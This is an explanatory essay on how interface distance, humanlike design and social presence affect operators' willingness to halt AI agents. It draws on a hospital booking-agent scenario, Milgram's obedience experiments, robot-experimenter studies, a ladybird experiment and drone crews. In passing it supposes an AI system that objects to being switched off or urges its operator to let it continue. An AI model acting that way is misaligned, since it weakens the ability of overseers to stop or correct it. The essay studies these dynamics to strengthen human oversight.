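# How interface distance and social presence affect people's willingness to halt AI systems

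## Stopping an AI system: the terms and the question

AI systems increasingly act on their own, for example by booking appointments, changing records, and writing and running code. Usually a person watches the system and can stop it, and some laws require the maker to provide a way to do so. But a person who can stop the system may not be willing to. Two features of the interface may affect that willingness: how much the system seems like a person, and how much the operator perceives of the people it affects.

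Suppose a hospital outpatient department has handed its bookings to an AI agent, a program that reads the clinic lists and moves, confirms or cancels appointments without asking first. The agent starts cancelling follow-up visits that patients still need. The booking supervisor sees the cancellations as lines of text in a log. They look odd to her, but a consultant may be off sick, and the agent may have picked up a notice she hasn't seen. If she presses stop, the agent drops all its work, including what it was doing correctly, and she has to sort out the bookings by phone.

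The agent could instead have a name, Ava, and a warm voice. It wishes the supervisor good morning and tells her how the bookings are going, and to stop it she has to cut it off mid-sentence. Or the agent could remain a plain log while the way the screen presents the patients changes. One screen could show a photograph of the patient with each cancellation, and another only a running total, "41 appointments changed". The fault, the button and the harm to the patients are the same in all these versions, but how readily the supervisor presses the button might differ.

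### The terms

The supervisor is an *operator*, a person who supervises a machine or AI system and can stop it. To *halt* a system is to interrupt it, refuse an action it proposes, switch it off or withdraw it from use. Someone who finds it easy to refuse a single proposed cancellation may be reluctant to shut down the whole agent.

*Interface distance* is a property of the equipment. It is how much the interface removes from the operator's senses, and it increases from interfaces that offer touch and sight to those that offer only text or a single number. *Social presence* is the feeling of dealing with another being rather than a tool. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, make a similar distinction between what a technology can deliver and what its user experiences, and the 152 studies they gathered suggest that the two are only loosely related. People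 mostly felt more presence over voice or video than over text, but none of the five direct comparisons between a desktop screen and a virtual-reality headset found a difference. Measurements of social presence are also inconsistent. Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021), in *Social Presence*, a paper on online learning, complain that the field has too many competing definitions and scales to cohere.

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In *Beyond the Machine*, Curșeu and Radu (2026) point out that researchers also use the word for humanlike design, which invites confusion. A name, voice or face is a design cue that may not lead people to attribute human traits to the system. *Abstraction* means showing a system or its effects as text, symbols or summaries, without a face, voice or persona.

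### The media equation

The usual explanation for why a name and a voice matter to someone who knows that Ava is software goes back to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in the 1990s. They held that people, without thinking, apply the same social rules to computers and other media that they apply to one another. They called this the media equation, short for "media equal real life". The version for computers is called *computers are social actors*.

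The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People similarly tend to give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself than to a third party. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I", and the students later denied having been polite to it, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on health apps. Related experiments found that people preferred computers that flattered them and, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, cooperated more with a computer on their own colour team.

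Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain responds to social cues automatically, whatever their source. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief. Operators like the supervisor can therefore say sincerely that Ava has no feelings and still flinch at cutting it off.

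The 1994 result rests on ten students per group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and failed to reproduce the result, finding averages of 5.7 on both machines. This seriously weakens the claim, which Heyselaar quotes from Reeves and Nass, that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". Heyselaar also suggests that people will stop responding socially to chatbots and robots once they are used to them, but one failed replication with a mute desktop machine is not enough evidence for that. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data over a network, which would have given them reason to be polite on both.

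*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) more usefully suggests asking which features turn a computer back into a social actor. A voice and a name are obvious candidates. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may keep responding to an AI system as if it were human even when they know it is an AI.

### Two distances

The supervisor's screen separates her from both the AI system and the people it affects. *Distance from the AI* is the interface distance between her and the system she might stop, while *distance from the affected people* is the interface distance between her and those whom the system's actions help or harm. Ava's voice reduces the distance from the AI, and the photographs reduce the distance from the affected people.

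One design decision can change both. Suppose the hospital replaces Ava and the photographs with a dashboard that has a status light for the agent and a total for the patients. The supervisor no longer feels that she is interrupting somebody, which should make stopping easier. She also no longer sees the man who has waited five months for his scan, which should make stopping seem less urgent. Whether a more abstract interface makes people readier to halt the system therefore depends on what it abstracts. The hospital could also make only one of these changes, for example by replacing Ava with a status light but keeping the patients' photographs.

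A small inequality helps to keep the effects apart. It is bookkeeping made up for this purpose and not a published model. A person halts when

**p × H > C + S**

Here *p* is the operator's belief, from 0 to 1, that the system is doing harm, and *H* is how bad that harm feels to the operator if it is real. *C* is the practical burden of stopping, including phone calls, delay and a reprimand if the agent turns out to have been right. *S* is the social discomfort of stopping, such as guilt, awkwardness or a sense of rudeness.

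Harm and costs are measured here in minutes of tedious work the supervisor would put up with. With the plain log, she thinks there is a 50% chance that something is wrong (p = 0.5). She would accept 40 minutes of tedium to prevent the harm if she were certain of it (H = 40). The phone calls will take 15 minutes (C = 15), and the awkwardness of stopping an agent she sees only through a log is equivalent to about 1 minute (S = 1). She stops the agent because p × H is 20 and C + S is only 16. Equivalently, she stops it when p exceeds (C + S) / H, which is 0.40 here. All the figures are invented, and p stays at 0.5 throughout.

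| Version of the scene | H | C | S | p × H | C + S | Does she halt? | Belief needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 40 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 16 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Agent with name and voice | 40 | 15 | 7 | 20 | 22 | No | 0.55 |
| Plain agent, patients' faces | 60 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 16 | Yes | 0.27 |
| Plain agent, patients as a count | 25 | 15 | 1 | 12.5 | 16 | No | 0.64 |
| Name and voice, patients' faces | 60 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 22 | Yes | 0.37 |

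With these numbers, the count does more than the voice to keep the agent running. Different numbers could reverse this, so experiments are needed to measure H and S.

The table also simplifies by holding p constant. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people interacted with an AI system for financial decisions. The more humanlike the system seemed, the more they trusted it and the less risky they thought its advice was. If this carries over to Ava, her voice lowers p as well as raising S, and both changes make stopping less likely. But participants who knew a lot about finance saw more risk in a humanlike adviser, and operators might too, since they are supposed to know their field. The effect may also depend on where people live. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports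 that humanlike design did not raise trust and engagement everywhere.

Photographs can change p too. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, examined 3.4 million ordering sessions at an American children's hospital system. They looked for cases where a clinician cancelled an order and placed the same one for a different child within minutes, a good sign that the first order was for the wrong patient. The odds of this were 40 percent lower when the record held a photograph. The study did not involve AI. Nobody assigned the photographs at random, so other differences between the patients might explain part of the gap. Still, the most likely explanation is that clinicians could see from the face that they had the wrong child, which has little to do with sympathy.

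### Two roles

S can arise in two ways, because an AI can hold two roles towards its operator. It can be the one who would be hurt by stopping, as when a robot objects to being switched off. Much weaker cues can have the same effect. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) mentions a participant who felt sorry for a writing program when changing a sentence it had written, although most of the others found this easier than editing a human teammate's sentence. The AI can also be the authority or colleague who would be contradicted, in which case the operator feels presumptuous rather than sorry for it. This second role also affects p, since an operator who thinks that Ava generally knows best will take the odd cancellations for good ones.

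Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how strong each role is. Their review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, covered 162 studies that compared people's responses to an artificial partner and to a human one who performed equally well. Moral engagement, which includes moral acts, moral intentions and guilt, was 0.38 standard deviations lower towards the artificial partner. The differences were close to zero for social alignment, which includes taking a partner's advice (0.004), and for trust as shown in behaviour (0.02).

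People seem to feel less moral concern for an AI than for a human, but to align with it about as much as they would with a human colleague. For an operator who ought to overrule an AI, going along with it would therefore be a greater risk than feeling sorry for it. I would not rely heavily on this inference, partly because the moral figure comes from only eight studies and "alignment" combines taking advice with behaviors such as moving in step. The review also did not include halting among the 23 responses it pooled.

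### What studies measure

Experiments in this area report four kinds of outcome: whether people stop the machine, how long they hesitate, how they feel, and what they say they would do. These results can conflict even within one experiment. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off. The robot was chatty with some people and businesslike with others.

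The robot's manner made no significant difference to whether people tried to stop it. It did affect their *hesitation time*, the seconds between being allowed to stop a machine and trying to do so. Unexpectedly, people hesitated longer with the businesslike robot (8.7 seconds on average) than with the chatty one (5.5 seconds), and nearly all of the difference came from robots that objected. The chatty manner was also linked to more stress, since people liked the chatty robot better and greater liking was associated with more stress afterwards. The experiment therefore suggests that the effect of a sociable manner depends on what is measured.

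Hesitation time can be measured only for people who pressed the button, so the average leaves out the 14 who left the robot on, who were arguably the most reluctant. A pause also doesn't have to mean sympathy. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that people hesitated when a machinelike robot made an emotional plea because the plea didn't fit what they had seen of it so far.

Feelings about the affected people are also a poor guide to action. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, most of which varied how much an appeal told about an individual child. A photograph and a personal story changed what people felt but did not raise the sums they said they would give, and in one study people said they would give less after the more personal appeal. Photographs on the supervisor's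 screen could therefore upset her more without making her more likely to press stop, although these donations were hypothetical and donating differs from halting a system. In the inequality, H is the weight that the harm carries in the decision, which a questionnaire about distress may not capture.

What people say they would do is even less reliable. Nass's students denied being polite, but their own ratings showed that they were. Zhou and colleagues found that people who imagined an interaction held the AI much less responsible for outcomes than a human, with a gap of 0.63 standard deviations. In live interactions the gap was 0.19 and not statistically significant, though only three studies were live. People asked in a survey whether they would switch off Ava may therefore feel more detached than they would with its voice in the room.

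Much of the research on social presence measures none of these four things. Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026), in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, pooled 165 studies with 54,917 participants and found that social presence is strongly associated with customer satisfaction, engagement and loyalty. Those findings give firms a reason to give their agents names and voices, but they are little help in predicting whether an operator would halt one. The effects weakened in long-term encounters, which could matter for a supervisor who hears the same voice every working day.

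## Milgram's obedience experiments: distance from the victim and from the authority

The best-known evidence on whether people stop, rather than how they feel about stopping, comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, without a computer. An authority figure repeatedly told volunteers to give a man electric shocks, and halting meant refusing to go on. Milgram varied how close the volunteer was to the victim and to the authority, so his results bear on two of the quantities in the inequality above: how bad the harm feels (H) and how awkward it is to stop (S).

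### The procedure

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes recruiting people in New Haven through a newspaper advertisement and letters. He offered $4, plus 50 cents for carfare, for an hour's help with a study of memory. The volunteers included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, nearly all of them men. Each met two men who were playing parts. One was the *experimenter*, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, and the other was a mild 47-year-old who posed as another volunteer. The volunteer and the 47-year-old drew slips of paper, supposedly to decide who would be the *teacher* and who the *learner*. Both slips said "Teacher" and the volunteer drew first, so the volunteer always became the teacher.

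The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". To make the machine believable, the experimenter gave the teacher a 45-volt shock, the only real shock in the experiment.

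The teacher read out word pairs and then tested the learner on them. For each mistake, he had to announce the voltage and press the switch, moving up one switch each time. The learner followed a script and got about three in four answers wrong. In the standard version, he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, was screaming by 270 and fell silent after 330. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

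When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter was supposed to use four prods in order. He first asked the teacher to go on, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on". He started over with the first prod at each new hesitation. A teacher who still refused after the fourth prod counted as having halted, and the session ended. A teacher who had pressed the 450-volt switch three times counted as obedient.

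The practical cost of stopping (C) was close to zero, since Milgram could not punish volunteers and they lost nothing by refusing. People who only hear the procedure described expect almost everyone to stop. All 110 people Milgram asked said they would stop at some point, and the psychiatrists among them guessed that about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest shock level.

### Moving the victim

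In pilot sessions the learner did not protest, and nearly every teacher went to the highest shock level despite the warning labels. These teachers knew about the harm only from the numbers and words on a panel, much like a supervisor whose screen shows a running total. Milgram added protests because too few teachers refused without them for him to study refusal.

Milgram then ran four conditions with 40 men in each. In the first, *remote*, the learner was in the next room and the teacher heard only pounding on the wall at 300 volts. In the second, the teacher could also hear the learner's voice. In the third, the learner sat a few feet away in the same room. In the fourth, the learner received a shock only while his hand lay on a metal plate, and from 150 volts he refused to put it there, so the teacher had to force it down.

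The table shows how many participants went to 450 volts and includes three later conditions relevant to the authority's distance. The counts match those Milgram states in his text. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts for all the conditions against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| Condition | Learner | Experimenter | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
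| Remote | Next room, pounds on the wall | In the room | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Voice | Next room, audible | In the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | A few feet away | In the room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Touch | Teacher holds his hand down | In the room | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| New baseline | Next room, audible, mentions heart trouble | In the room | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Telephone | Next room, audible | Leaves, then telephones | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
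| Recorded orders | Next room, audible | Leaves a recording | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |

Participants obeyed less when the learner was in the same room, but hearing his voice or being told of his heart trouble made no difference. With the learner behind a wall, 51 of 80 men gave the maximum shock (64 percent), compared with 28 of 80 (35 percent) when he was beside them. Only four fewer men obeyed when they had to touch him than when they could just see him. That gap could easily be chance, since obedience fell from 26 men to 20 when Milgram changed only the two actors.

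Milgram offered six explanations for why proximity mattered, but the four conditions can't distinguish between them. A victim in view arouses more sympathy and is harder to put out of mind. One man in the remote condition said he had begun to forget there was anybody out there. A victim in the room can also watch the teacher, who may feel ashamed. The connection between the switch and the cry of pain is easier to ignore when there is a wall between them. The wall also leaves the teacher and the experimenter as a pair, while a victim in the room is a possible ally against the experimenter. Finally, people may have learned from everyday life not to hurt those next to them.

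A photograph beside each cancelled appointment on the screen could arouse sympathy and keep the patient in mind, but the patient can't see the supervisor or side with her against a manager. If shame at being watched and alliance with the victim account for most of Milgram's effect, photographs will have a much smaller effect than the victim's presence did in his experiments. People can also avoid looking at the photographs. In some of Milgram's pilot sessions, the teacher could dimly see the learner through silvered glass, and many teachers turned their heads away and kept giving shocks.

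Closeness to the victim can also come from a personal relationship. In a little-known condition that Milgram left out of his book, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. The learner sat in the next room, as in the voice condition, but only 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts. Knowing the learner seems to have reduced obedience at least as much as seeing a stranger did, though the sample was small.

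### Moving the authority

In the telephone condition, the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by phone. Full obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants to 9 of 40. Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, prints 20.5 percent beside the second count, but 9 of 40 is 22.5 percent.

Several of the men who stayed at the generator also lied to the experimenter over the phone, saying they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. This spared the learner and avoided an argument. In other sessions, the experimenter returned to the room after a teacher had refused him by phone, and he could often get him to resume the shocks.

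Both observations suggest that people kept giving shocks partly because stopping meant defying the experimenter to his face. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2025) reports a recent reinterpretation along these lines by Russell and Künstler. Milgram had noted that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Künstler sorted Milgram's conditions by whether stopping required a clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61 percent of people continued to the highest shock level where it did, compared with 11.25 percent where it didn't. The two groups of conditions differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to embarrassment. But the pressure against stopping was almost entirely social, since the volunteers had almost nothing else to lose.

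People stop more readily when the victim is near and less readily when the authority is near. An interface that brings both closer, such as a video call with the patient and the manager, could therefore leave an operator about as willing to stop as before.

### All the conditions together

Milgram mostly compared his conditions two at a time, while Haslam and colleagues treated them as one data set. Milgram ran 23 conditions with 780 people and reported 18 of the conditions in his book. Haslam and colleagues dropped two conditions in which going to 450 volts meant *disobeying* the experimenter, which left 21 conditions and 740 people. Of these people, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts, well below the famous figure of 65 percent.

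They coded each condition on 14 properties and ran a logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each property changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay fixed. Eight properties predicted obedience:

- People went to 450 volts less often when the learner was closer, and when he was a friend or relative.
- They also did so less often when the experimenter was away, when he left the choice of shock to them, when two experimenters disagreed, and when fellow teachers refused.
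- They did so more often when somebody else pressed the switch.
- Oddly, they also did so more often when the orders came from an ordinary volunteer instead of a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlap between the codes.

The coefficient for the experimenter's absence is −1.14, so the odds of a participant giving the maximum shock were about a third of what they were with him in the room (e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32). But the experimenter's distance explained much less than his conduct, scoring 0.013 compared with 0.116 on a rough measure of explanatory power that runs from 0 to 1. The relation between teacher and learner scored 0.110. The strongest single predictor was whether the experimenter gave orders at all. When Milgram let 40 people choose the shock level, one of them used the 450-volt switch.

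The regression is less independent of the two-way comparisons than it looks. It estimates 17 coefficients, including the intercept, from only 19 distinguishable set-ups, and several properties each occur in only one condition. For properties such as "friend or relative" and "somebody else pressed the switch", the coefficient reflects little more than that one condition's result.

Doliński and Grzyb (2024), at SWPS University in Poland, ran a better test of the two distances in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room layouts, with 20 women and 20 men in each. The experimenter and the learner were each either in the teacher's room or next door. Milgram had never tested the layout that should produce the most refusals, with the learner in the room and the experimenter outside it. For ethical reasons, the sessions went no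 further than the tenth switch, 150 volts.

According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 69 of 80 people pressed all ten switches with the experimenter in the room, and 59 of 80 did with him next door. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 pressed all ten, compared with 70 of 80 with the learner next door. The two pairs should have the same total, but they add up to 128 and 127, so one number is off by one. This hardly matters for the effect of the learner's distance, but it does for the experimenter's, because the difference between 69 and 59 is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05 on a simple comparison of proportions). Both effects are in the same direction as Milgram's but a good deal smaller, perhaps because most people will go as far as 150 volts in any layout.

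### Objections and replies

Milgram devised his conditions as he went along and ran them at different times, so a difference between two of them may have causes other than the one he intended to test. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. If the experimenter argued harder in some conditions than in others, part of the apparent effect of distance may be due to his persistence, and no regression on the official descriptions can remove it. The Polish study used random assignment, which avoids the timing problem, and it shows that Milgram got the directions of his effects right, but it can't confirm their size.

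The small size of the groups is a weaker objection. With 40 people, a rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the difference between sight and touch could be due to chance. The difference between the next room and the same room is large enough to hold up, as is the telephone result.

Doubt about the shocks is the hardest objection to answer. Many participants were apparently sceptical, and Milgram's notes suggest that some conditions were difficult to take seriously. Someone who suspects a trick has a low p in the inequality. Doubt could therefore be mistaken for an effect of distance. The cries through the wall were recorded, and a man who hears them can suspect this more easily than a man who watches the learner writhe beside him. The drop from 64 to 35 percent might then reflect stronger belief as well as stronger sympathy. Haslam and colleagues had no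 measure of belief in their analysis and list this among its limits.

Defenders of the experiments can point to how participants behaved. Milgram describes men who mopped their brows and fumbled with cigarettes afterwards, and most participants rated their tension in the middle or upper part of a 14-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief that no one was being hurt. Uzelac and Yang, in a teaching chapter also called *Obedience to Authority*, mention a version with a virtual learner. Everyone knew that she wasn't really being hurt, but people still complied more when they couldn't see or hear her. So distance can affect obedience even when participants know the harm isn't real.

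In a 2009 replication, Jerry Burger found that 70 percent of people were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that chance could explain. In a 2015 Polish replication, 90 percent complied fully up to 150 volts. High obedience evidently wasn't specific to 1961, but these figures don't show what the participants believed.

Researchers also disagree about why people went on. Milgram thought they entered an *agentic state*, in which they saw themselves as the experimenter's instruments and gave up responsibility to him. Yet when he later asked them to divide up the blame, fully obedient people gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. The rival account, *engaged followership*, is that they believed in the scientific purpose and wanted to help. Its supporters point out that the first three prods, which were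 mostly appeals, often worked, while the fourth, a direct order, always failed. Grzyb and Doliński reply that the fourth prod also broke a promise that people could leave whenever they liked. They add that in another recent experiment, people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the study as commercial market research.

The accounts predict different things about what would help an operator halt an AI system. If embarrassment keeps her going, a stop button she can press unseen should help a great deal. If she goes on because she believes in the project, that button will help very little, and evidence that the system is failing at its purpose should help more.

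### A robot as the victim

In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) gave a robot the learner's role. The robot sat on a table in front of the participant, connected by cables to the shock console. It could make faces and shake its arms, and its movements grew stronger as the voltage rose. Through a loudspeaker it protested in a synthetic voice, for example "My circuits cannot handle the voltage" and "I refuse to go on with the experiment". The experimenter stayed in the room and, if participants wanted to stop, urged them up to three times to continue.

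All 20 participants, students and employees of a Dutch technical university, went to 450 volts. They showed compassion for the robot but always continued when urged.

All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's Dutch experiment went to the maximum, compared with 40 percent in Milgram's same-room condition, which Bartneck and Hu chose because their robot was in full view. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 35 against Milgram's better-known figure of 65 percent, but the learner in that condition was behind a wall, so 40 percent is the fairer comparison. Neither figure comes from a proper control group, because Milgram's participants were Americans in the early 1960s and the Dutch experiment had no human learner. With only 20 participants, the true refusal rate could also be around 15 percent. And because everyone reached the maximum, the experiment can't show how much further they would have gone,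 as Bartneck and Hu admit.

In Bartneck and Hu's experiment, the robot begged people to stop what they were doing to it, whereas an AI system that objects to being switched off asks its operator to leave it running. In both cases a machine's plea conflicts with a human's instruction, and in the experiment every participant followed the instruction. An operator whose manager tells her to shut down a pleading robot might well comply too, whatever she feels. The experiment doesn't show what an operator would do if she had to decide alone, because none of its participants had to.

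### A robot as the authority

Other researchers put the robot in the experimenter's role. In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people rename computer files by hand, a deliberately dull task. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes the two supervisors as a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat and a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. Both used escalating prods modelled on Milgram's.

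IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46 percent of people supervised by a robot kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, even after saying they wanted to quit. Some argued with the robot first. Under a human supervisor, 86 percent continued to the end, according to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*. The robot was clearly the weaker authority, but it kept nearly half of the participants working even though it was toy-sized and couldn't do anything to them.

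Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this to robots with different bodies and to one that a person controlled remotely. About half of the participants again continued after saying that they wanted to stop. The study detected no effect from the robot's body or how autonomous it seemed, though this is weak evidence that neither has an effect. The researchers suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more. If so, removing an AI system's face would do little to make operators more willing to halt it when they regard it as the one in charge.

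More recently, the gap between obedience to robots and to humans has looked smaller. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the dull-task experiment in Poland. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports obedience rates of 63 percent under a robot and 75 percent under a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, which may be a form of covert resistance, as when Milgram's participants pressed the lowest switch while the experimenter was on the phone.

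*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared participants who were ordered by a robot to shock a person in the next room with participants who were ordered by a professor, with 20 in each group. *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, from Science in Poland, reports that 90 percent of each group pressed all ten switches and that the four people who refused did so at the seventh, eighth or ninth. With only 20 people per group and nearly everyone obeying, the study could have missed a real difference of almost 20 percentage points. The robot was also speaking for a university that had invited and paid the participants, so some of the authority they obeyed was presumably human.

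### From the shock generator to an AI system

In all of Milgram's conditions the machine was a panel of switches within arm's reach of the teacher. It had no name or voice, and Milgram never varied the teacher's distance from it, so his experiments do not show whether Ava is harder to stop than a plain log. They are relevant to the operator's distance from the people affected and from whoever wants the work to continue. The one who wants it to continue could be her manager, or the AI system itself if it tells her to carry on. The results with robot experimenters suggest that some people would give in to it.

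The distress of Milgram's victim also made the harm more obvious than it is in most AI failures. Participants who even partly believed in the shocks heard a man screaming because of them, whereas the hospital supervisor sees odd cancellations that may be correct. Bringing the patients closer will help her only if they show distress, and a patient who doesn't yet know that his appointment is gone won't show any.

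A larger difference is what stopping requires. Milgram's teacher had to press a switch for every shock, so he could end the harm by doing nothing, whereas an AI agent keeps going unless the operator steps in. Two of Milgram's less famous conditions are closer to the AI case. In one, the participant only read out the words while another man pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, more than in any other condition where the learner protested. Many of them said afterwards that the man at the switch was responsible.

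The other began when the experimenter left the room and an apparent fellow volunteer proposed raising the shocks step by step. Sixteen of 20 participants refused to go along. The man then took over the generator while the participant watched. Most of the 16 protested, but in 11 of the sessions he still reached 450 volts. In the other five, the participants appear to have stopped him physically, for instance by pulling the plug or holding him back. All 16 had decided that the shocks were wrong and refused to give them, but only about a third stopped someone else from giving them. Pressing a stop button is easier than restraining a stranger, so operators of AI systems should intervene more often than that. But someone who would never cancel those appointments herself may still watch an agent cancel them without stopping it.

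## Killing at a distance: an insect experiment and drone crews

In Milgram's experiments, the learner was at most in the next room from the teacher, and the experimenter was at most a telephone call away. The crew of an armed drone may be on another continent from the person they kill, but they watch their targets in close-up, often for hours. They therefore help to separate the effect of physical distance from the effect of seeing little detail. If distance alone explained why the wall made so much difference, one might expect drone crews to feel no reluctance at all. Most of the hospital supervisor's patients will be somewhere else whatever the hospital does, but the hospital can choose how much of them her screen shows.

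### The old claim

Dave Grossman's *On Killing* is the best-known statement of the view that distance makes killing easier. He argues that most people strongly resist killing another person, and that this resistance weakens as the target gets farther away. Grossman and a co-author write, in a passage quoted in Joseph Campo's study of American drone crews, that dropping bombs from 20,000 feet is psychologically "not at all difficult", and that there is no sign of anyone refusing to do it.

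In a philosophical version of the claim, what the attacker can perceive matters more. Someone who fights through a screen doesn't meet the opponent's vulnerable face and body, which normally hold people back from killing. If so, a good enough camera should restore some of that restraint, however far away the opponent is.

For most of the history of air warfare, the two versions predicted the same thing, because attackers who moved farther away also saw less. In *The Distance Paradox*, Peter Lee traces the relationship between distance and what attackers could see from the First World War to the Reaper, a large armed drone that the Royal Air Force has flown since 2007. The table draws on his examples.

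| Attacker | Distance from the target | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot, 1918 | About 100 yards | Pieces falling off the other aircraft, then the crash |
| Bomber crew, Second World War | Up to 25,000 feet | A burning city, but no individuals |
| Crew firing a cruise missile, 2003 | Over 500 kilometres | Little or nothing, since the missile follows a stored programme |
| Reaper crew | Thousands of kilometres | A person, his family, and the body afterwards |

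Reaper crews are physically far from their targets but see them as if from much closer. Lee calls this the distance paradox, and estimates that at maximum zoom a crew sees about as much as the fighter pilot did from 100 yards.

### The ladybird machine

Because nobody can ethically test Grossman's claim by having people kill each other, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge, tested it with ladybirds in 2017. They chose ladybirds because people tend to find them lucky or cute. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how the researchers asked 317 students to try out a machine in which a conveyor belt carried ladybirds, each in a clear plastic capsule, to a grinder. Each student had ten ladybirds and had to kill at least two, supposedly to give the machine a fair test. After that they could stop whenever they liked. The machine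 was a fake, and no ladybirds died.

Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from another room and saw and heard it over a video call. The researchers told half of this remote group that the machine was nearby and the other half that it was across the country in Virginia.

Students working remotely killed more ladybirds than those beside the machine. Believing that the machine was in Virginia made no significant difference, which surprised Rutchick, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). Both remote groups had the same video link and differed only in how far away they believed the machine was. The researchers therefore concluded that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

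The same laboratory has since repeated the experiment, with a less clear result. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), including Rutchick, recruited 219 students and used only two conditions, the same room and a different room. Four students refused to take part, two when they heard what the machine did and two when they saw how it worked. The researchers excluded ten more who had seen through the deception, which left 205 people to compare.

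| Average | Same room | Different room | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybirds killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Negative feeling, on a 9-point scale | 5.91 | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| Felt distance, on a 9-point scale | 4.17 | 5.12 | 0.59 |

People in the other room felt less bad, but on average they killed only about half a ladybird more, a difference that chance could easily explain. This doesn't refute the 2017 finding, because Katz and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.18, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Distance may well make people kill a little more, but these two experiments give no reason to expect a large effect.

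Katz and colleagues also tried to find out why distance dulled people's feelings. They asked whether participants had focused on the big picture, whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, how real and vivid the task felt, and how far away the machine and the ladybirds seemed. Only this sense of distance differed significantly between the rooms. Participants who felt farther away felt less bad, and those who felt less bad killed more.

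The evidence is weakest for the last link in that chain, because participants rated their feelings after they had finished. Someone who has just ground up ten ladybirds has a reason to say it wasn't so upsetting. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the feelings or the killing came first.

Their measure of felt distance also averages how far people felt from the machine with how far they felt from the ladybirds, which were always in the same place as the machine. The two distances matter separately for AI, because an operator's AI system and the people it affects are usually in different places. The experiment is still useful for thinking about halting, because participants had to decide when to stop and nobody urged them on. C and S in the inequality were therefore close to zero, and distance from the victims still had little effect on when people stopped.

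### Detached or involved?

Critics of drone warfare expected distance to have a much larger effect than the difference of half a ladybird in the insect experiment. Lee quotes a 2010 report that expressed the fear that drone operators see "mere blips on a screen" and so attack more readily. Laurie Calhoun compared killing by drone to shopping on Amazon. In an article on his study, Campo (2015) writes that such claims imply crews would never hesitate, never question an order to kill, and feel nothing afterwards.

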